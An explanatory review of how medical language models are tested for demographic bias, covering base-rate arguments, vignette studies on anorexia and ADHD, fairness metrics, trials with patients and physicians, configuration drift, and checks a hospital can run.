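GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the discarded racial adjustment, Claude made a larger one, and Gemini hardly adjusted for race. GPT-4 and Claude also overestimated kidney function in White patients, so they would still miss kidney disease in both groups without the racial adjustment. Companies have since replaced all three models, so these results don't show how current models behave.

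### The argument over base rates

The hardest cases are those in which a trait changes only the likelihood of a disease. How common a disease is in a group is called its base rate. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the patient's symptoms:

odds of disease given the symptoms = odds before considering the symptoms × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of women and 3% of men at a clinic have an eating disorder, and a patient has symptoms that are 10 times as common in people with the disorder as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 10).

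Woman: (10/90) × 10 = 1.11, a probability of 53%

Man: (3/97) × 10 = 0.31, a probability of 24%

A model asked for the single most likely diagnosis could therefore be right to name an eating disorder for the woman and something else for the man. If it ignored sex, it would underestimate the probability of an eating disorder in women and overestimate it in men. The base rate hardly matters when the evidence is much stronger. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability is 99% for the woman and 97% for the man.

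The main objection is that recorded base rates depend on whom doctors have diagnosed. If doctors miss two-thirds of the men with eating disorders, the recorded rate will be 1% instead of 3%, and the man's estimated probability falls to 9%. Suppose the clinic refers every patient whose probability is above 20%. It refers both patients if it uses the true rate, even though their probabilities differ, but only the woman if it uses the recorded rate. If the man does have an eating disorder, he will then be recorded as healthy, which keeps the recorded rate low.

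Models may not have learned the recorded rates accurately, either. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 misrepresented the racial mix of patients for 89% of the conditions tested, compared with 67% for GPT-4 in the earlier study. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described a disease as more prevalent in some group but included no figures. A model can easily exaggerate a difference if it has learned only which group has the higher rate.

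### Identical anorexia cases

Doctors often miss anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer patients, partly because they picture the typical patient as a thin, affluent White girl. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested whether models make the same mistake. They wrote clear and ambiguous versions of an anorexia case, each in three styles. They paired each of these six texts with 192 introductions, covering every combination of sex, race, age group, income, fluency in English, and urban or non-urban home. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but not GPT-5, had to name one diagnosis for each of the 1,152 vignettes.

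The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every answer to the clear version, whoever the patient was. For the ambiguous version, the rate was 23.6% and varied widely between groups.

| Patient (ambiguous version) | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 16% (calculated from the other figures) |

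The models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women, the opposite of what base rates and doctors' habits would predict. McCalla and colleagues suggest that training against gender stereotypes may have over-corrected, but they did not test this.

The differences by race are smaller than they appear in the abstract. Black patients got a diagnosis of depression 2.5 times as often as White patients. The abstract's figure, "over 6 times more likely", is based on the odds ratio. Requiring a single diagnosis can also magnify small shifts in a model's confidence.

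The differences between men and women are a more serious reason for doubt. None of the 720 answers about White women was depression, while about half of those about White men were. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients, so the overall excess for Black patients came entirely from women. Ten models that agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.41) would be unlikely to all show such an abrupt pattern.

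An accidental difference in symptoms between groups could explain the result. McCalla and colleagues say they kept the clinical text identical within each pair, but their paper describes the ambiguous version in two conflicting ways. One description says patients worry about gaining weight, but the patient in the printed example denies any preoccupation with food or weight, which makes depression a sensible answer. The vignettes are public, so other researchers can check whether the symptoms differed, but until someone does, the study is weak evidence about race.

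### ADHD and the choice of reference

If a difference can be legitimate, a tester needs to know how large it should be. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan had GPT-4o match symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to women or men. They compared the model's choices with the share of women among 2,110 adults diagnosed with ADHD at Dutch clinics, rather than treating an even split as unbiased.

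| Type of ADHD | Women among clinic patients | GPT-4o chose "women" over "men" | GPT-4o chose a woman's name over a man's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 59.2% | 80.4% | 38.5% |
| Hyperactive-impulsive | 72.7% | 72.3% | about 60% |
| Combined | 61.3% | 93.1% | 60.7% |

Whether a model's answers look skewed depends on the figure they are compared with. When names were used, GPT-4o linked the inattentive type to women 38.5% of the time, which is about 12 points below an even split and 21 points below the share in the Dutch clinics. But older studies found 1.6 to 2 men for every woman with ADHD of any type, which would make women 33–38% of patients and the model's figure about right.

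None of these references is clearly correct. The older studies may have undercounted women because doctors overlooked them. The Dutch figures describe people who reached a clinic as adults, and may include many women who were missed by doctors in childhood. The figure for the hyperactive-impulsive type comes from only 44 patients.

The order of the options is another problem. The prompts always listed "women" before "men" but listed the man's name before the woman's. GPT-4o chose women more often with the explicit words and less often with names, as it would if it tended to pick whichever option came first.

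### Deciding in advance which differences are acceptable

Many testers avoid the problem by leaving out cases where the trait matters. *Compared to What?* excluded questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer from its re-analysis of MedPerturb. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, a 2023 test, used 19 vignettes for which standard care did not depend on gender, race or social class. In one vignette, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for White patients and Black men, but not for Hispanic patients or Black women. The researchers saved only one answer per version, so some of these differences may have been due to chance.

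Excluding questions whose answers should differ between groups makes the remaining differences easier to interpret, but a model that never considers pregnancy would pass such a test. The tester still has to decide how to handle diseases that are merely more common in one group.

Bellibatlu and colleagues instead list in advance which differences are defensible, and in which direction, for each trait and decision. For example, patients with limited English may get more referrals and earlier follow-up, but not fewer referrals or later follow-up. They allow no exception for insurance when the model judges urgency or chooses pain relief. They also allow none for age, because doctors both underestimate how urgently older patients need care and treat some dying patients too aggressively.

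Settling the list before testing stops testers from explaining away unwelcome results. But the researchers wrote this list themselves, without clinicians' approval, and it covers only the direction of a difference, not its size. A model that sent every patient with limited English to a specialist would be changing its answers far too much, even though the direction is defensible.

Clinicians can also define a range of acceptable actions for each case. For example, either a weak or a strong opioid might be reasonable for a patient's pain. If the model gives the man a strong one and the woman a weak one, neither answer is a medical error, but a consistent pattern of such choices would still be unfair. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a flip rate that counts only pairs in which both answers are acceptable, to separate this kind of unfairness from ordinary mistakes.

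This measure ignores the worst cases. If the model gives the man a strong opioid and the woman nothing, her answer is outside the range and the pair drops out of the calculation. A model could improve its score by making more errors in borderline cases. Testers therefore need to report each group's errors as well.

Researchers also need a source for the ranges. Bellibatlu and colleagues drafted theirs from published guidelines. By the time of their paper, one geriatrician had reviewed four of the ranges, two of them outside her specialty. She pointed out that their four-step scale, from no painkiller to a strong opioid, leaves out combinations of drugs, which doctors often use. The researchers did not calculate the measure.

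A model that undertreats everyone equally can pass all these tests. Suppose 90% of the patients in a test need a strong painkiller, and the model gives it to only half of them, choosing the same cases for men and women. The flip rate, the signed difference and the equal opportunity difference would all be zero. Comparing the model's answers with reference answers would reveal the problem, unless the reference answers came from hospitals that undertreat patients in the same way. Guidelines can have the same fault, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from the health system whose disparities the test is meant to detect. To find this failure, testers need clinicians to judge what each patient needed, rather than what such patients usually get, and must report how often the model met that need in each group.

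## Do test results predict what happens in real use?

A test prompt contains everything the tester thinks the model needs, and the test ends when the model answers. In real use, a patient or clinician chooses what to tell the model, software may add text, and someone reads the answer and decides whether to follow it. Any of these steps can remove a gap between groups or create one, even if the model answers every group's test prompts equally well.

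### When the public uses a model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much performance drops when people consult a model themselves. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

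In a preregistered trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

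| A relevant condition was named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

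The drop between the first two rows was partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

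Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. Participants chose only slightly better, since 38.7% of the conditions they listed were relevant.

The trial compared models rather than groups of patients, but losses this large could easily create a gap between groups. Suppose a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has enough information, and users act on a correct suggestion half the time. If 80% of group A's users give enough information but only 60% of group B's do, then 38% of group A's users and 28.5% of group B's would name the right condition in their final answers. A test with counterfactual pairs would find no difference, because its template supplies the same facts for both groups.

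The participants were only imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but *PersonaChatBench* (2026) suggests that the problem remains. It compares two simulated users who began the same conversation with GPT-6 Sol about a patient whose vision had changed. One volunteered a history of parasitic disease and allergies, which the model used to refine its advice. The other asked for a focused plan, and the model gave one while some of the history was still missing.

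Simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores. Exam questions about the same conditions predicted those scores no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

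### When clinicians use a model

A doctor can supply missing facts and reject a model's bad advice, but might also trust the advice more for some patients than for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 50 US physicians. Each watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. The actor was a White man for half the physicians and a Black woman for the other half. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4.

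| Average score | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% |
| Gain, in questions out of four | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The gains were almost identical (p = 0.88 for the difference), and Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. That conclusion is too strong for a trial with 25 physicians per group. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference in gains, but the p-value implies a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or perhaps 10 allowing for rounding. The trial can therefore rule out that the advice helped with only one of the two patients, but not that it produced a gain of, for example, 20 points for one and 15 for the other.

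The trial's design also limits what we can conclude about the model. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prewritten GPT-4 answer, whichever patient was in the video, so the trial tested whether physicians respond differently to identical advice, not whether GPT-4 would give different advice depending on the patient. For the other two questions, the physicians wrote their own prompts. Race and sex changed together, only one actor played each patient, and all the results come from a single case.

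The physicians' starting scores were 16 points higher for the Black woman. An earlier study with the same videos had led the researchers to expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. If so, the physicians may also have used the advice differently than they normally would.

### A result belongs to one configuration

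On the first question, the right answer was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians chose it at first, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4's prepared answer, from April 2023, recommended the emergency department, and the model gave similar advice in repeated checks until August. When the researchers ran the prompts again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead, which could have led a physician who relied on it to make the most common mistake.

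Companies can change a hosted model without telling its users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model version, an edited prompt template or an updated collection of documents can each change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends that testers use a locked model version, keep the settings fixed and send each case separately, so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. This makes a test repeatable, but the result applies to the locked version, which may not be the one patients use.

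The same model can also behave differently in two products. Companies and hospitals usually add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Such instructions can greatly affect the answers. In the re-test of the ChatGPT Health vignettes, removing the answering instructions roughly doubled the under-triage of emergencies. In the pain study, two copies of one model differed by 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high opioid dose.

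The prompting method can also affect whether a tester finds a racial difference. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate for Hispanic men than for White men with self-consistency, which means taking the most common of several answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less accurate for Asian men than for Black men with a basic prompt. GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in the text-only test. The p-values for the Claude and Gemini differences were between 0.02 and 0.04, but with 108 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five results below 0.05. The prompting method may therefore have had no real effect on bias, yet a tester who tried only one method could have reported a racial difference or missed it.

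Conversation history is harder to reproduce in a test. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows that ChatGPT may save details about users without being asked, although OpenAI says it has trained the system not to save sensitive information unprompted. Two people who type the same question may therefore give the model different context, but most tests start from an empty conversation.

In a system that acts in several steps, one answer affects what the model sees next. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that if a change in the patient's description leads their system to order different tests, it will receive different results and may then make different decisions about admission or treatment. A test of single answers would not detect these later differences. They tested bare models rather than a product in use at a hospital, so they don't treat their results as assurance about any such product.

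### Evidence from real patients

There is little published evidence on how deployed systems treat different groups. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) come closest in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, a study of ordinary ChatGPT use. They believe it is the first safety evaluation of real health conversations linked to users' demographic details. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories and state their age and gender. The histories contained 15,555 health conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of the answers.

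The share of conversations rated high-risk was 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. It was 33–48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition, but only 8–12% for general health information. In India, Brazil and Pakistan, the share of health conversations that were about symptoms was 6 to 9 percentage points higher for women than for men. If these extra symptom conversations replaced requests for general information, women would receive high-risk answers roughly 2 or 3 percentage points more often, even if ChatGPT answered each type of question equally safely for both sexes.

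The researchers then had Gemini rate the same answers again with a profile built from the user's earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 points. Fitness advice, which had looked among the safest, became some of the riskiest, because a diet or exercise plan that suits most people can harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. A test built on isolated prompts would miss this danger. But ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered, and Gemini may grade any answer more harshly after reading a list of someone's health problems.

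The high-risk share also rose with each generation of model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, before falling with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have started asking newer models harder questions, so the rise doesn't show that those models are less safe. Each conversation took the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to count as high-risk. No clinician checked the ratings against what happened to the users, and the sample was not representative, with only 36 people over 35 in India and 21 in Pakistan.

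Studies in clinics can follow patients to a diagnosis, but they tend to be small and selective. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview 100 patients before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the physicians who watched every conversation never had to stop one.

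These are good results for the patients who took part. But participants had to have English as their primary language and use a computer rather than a phone, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The patients it left out are among those for whom a difference would be most worrying. With a hundred patients, the study was also too small to compare groups.

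### What reporting standards ask for

Published studies would be more useful to hospitals if they routinely gave results by group. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) give a checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. They ask researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups.

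Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, adapted the checklist for language models. They ask researchers to report the configuration in detail, including the model's version, the prompts, settings such as temperature, and the date on which they ran a closed model. They also ask researchers to discuss fairness when interpreting their results. But the item on performance doesn't mention subgroups, so a study could satisfy it with one overall score. The guideline is meant to be updated regularly, so a later version could restore the subgroup requirement.

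Researchers often ignore existing fairness items. In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies of breast cancer reports, one study fully described its approach to fairness and six did not mention it. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that few of 23 studies addressed fairness, bias or the setting where the model would be used.

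Readers may misinterpret a reported subgroup result. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji told clinicians that ChatGPT Health did not show the biases found in other models, but the study was too small to rule them out.

### What a hospital can check itself

A hospital that wants to use a model for triage can run its own test before any patient depends on the model's answers. It should start with recent local cases, because its patients and note-taking style may differ from those in published tests. Clinicians should agree on what each patient needed rather than simply copy the recorded decision.

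The hospital should test the software that staff will use, with its real system prompt, settings and access to records. If the software retrieves old notes, the hospital must change the patient's sex there as well as in the triage form. The hospital should run a sample of cases several times to measure how much the answers vary when the case stays the same. It should also have some real patients and staff use the system, including people likely to give it less information.

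Comparisons between groups of local patients are still worth making, even though many will be imprecise. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on their emergency records was about the same across race, sex and language but fell steadily with age. On a scale from 0 to 1, their own model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.72, and the score of Nemotron, a general model, fell from 0.49 to 0.35. Older patients may be harder to diagnose, but a hospital with many elderly patients would still need to know about the drop. The main obstacle to these comparisons is that some groups are very small. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* used two test sets, one of which contained only two Black patients and one Asian patient.

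Once the system is in use, the hospital can record how often staff override it and how often it under-triages patients in each group. These records capture things a test can't, but they take a long time to collect. Suppose 500 patients a month need urgent care, 50 from a minority group, and the system under-triages 8% of the minority patients and 5% of the others. The hospital would need 14 months of records, covering about 690 minority patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The company might update the model several times before then.

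A hospital should keep a fixed set of counterfactual pairs and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt or the record system changes. Software can run several hundred pairs in hours. The hospital should also repeat the test on a schedule, since it may not hear about every update. If a new version does worse for one group, the hospital can go back to the old one, provided its contract with the supplier allows that.
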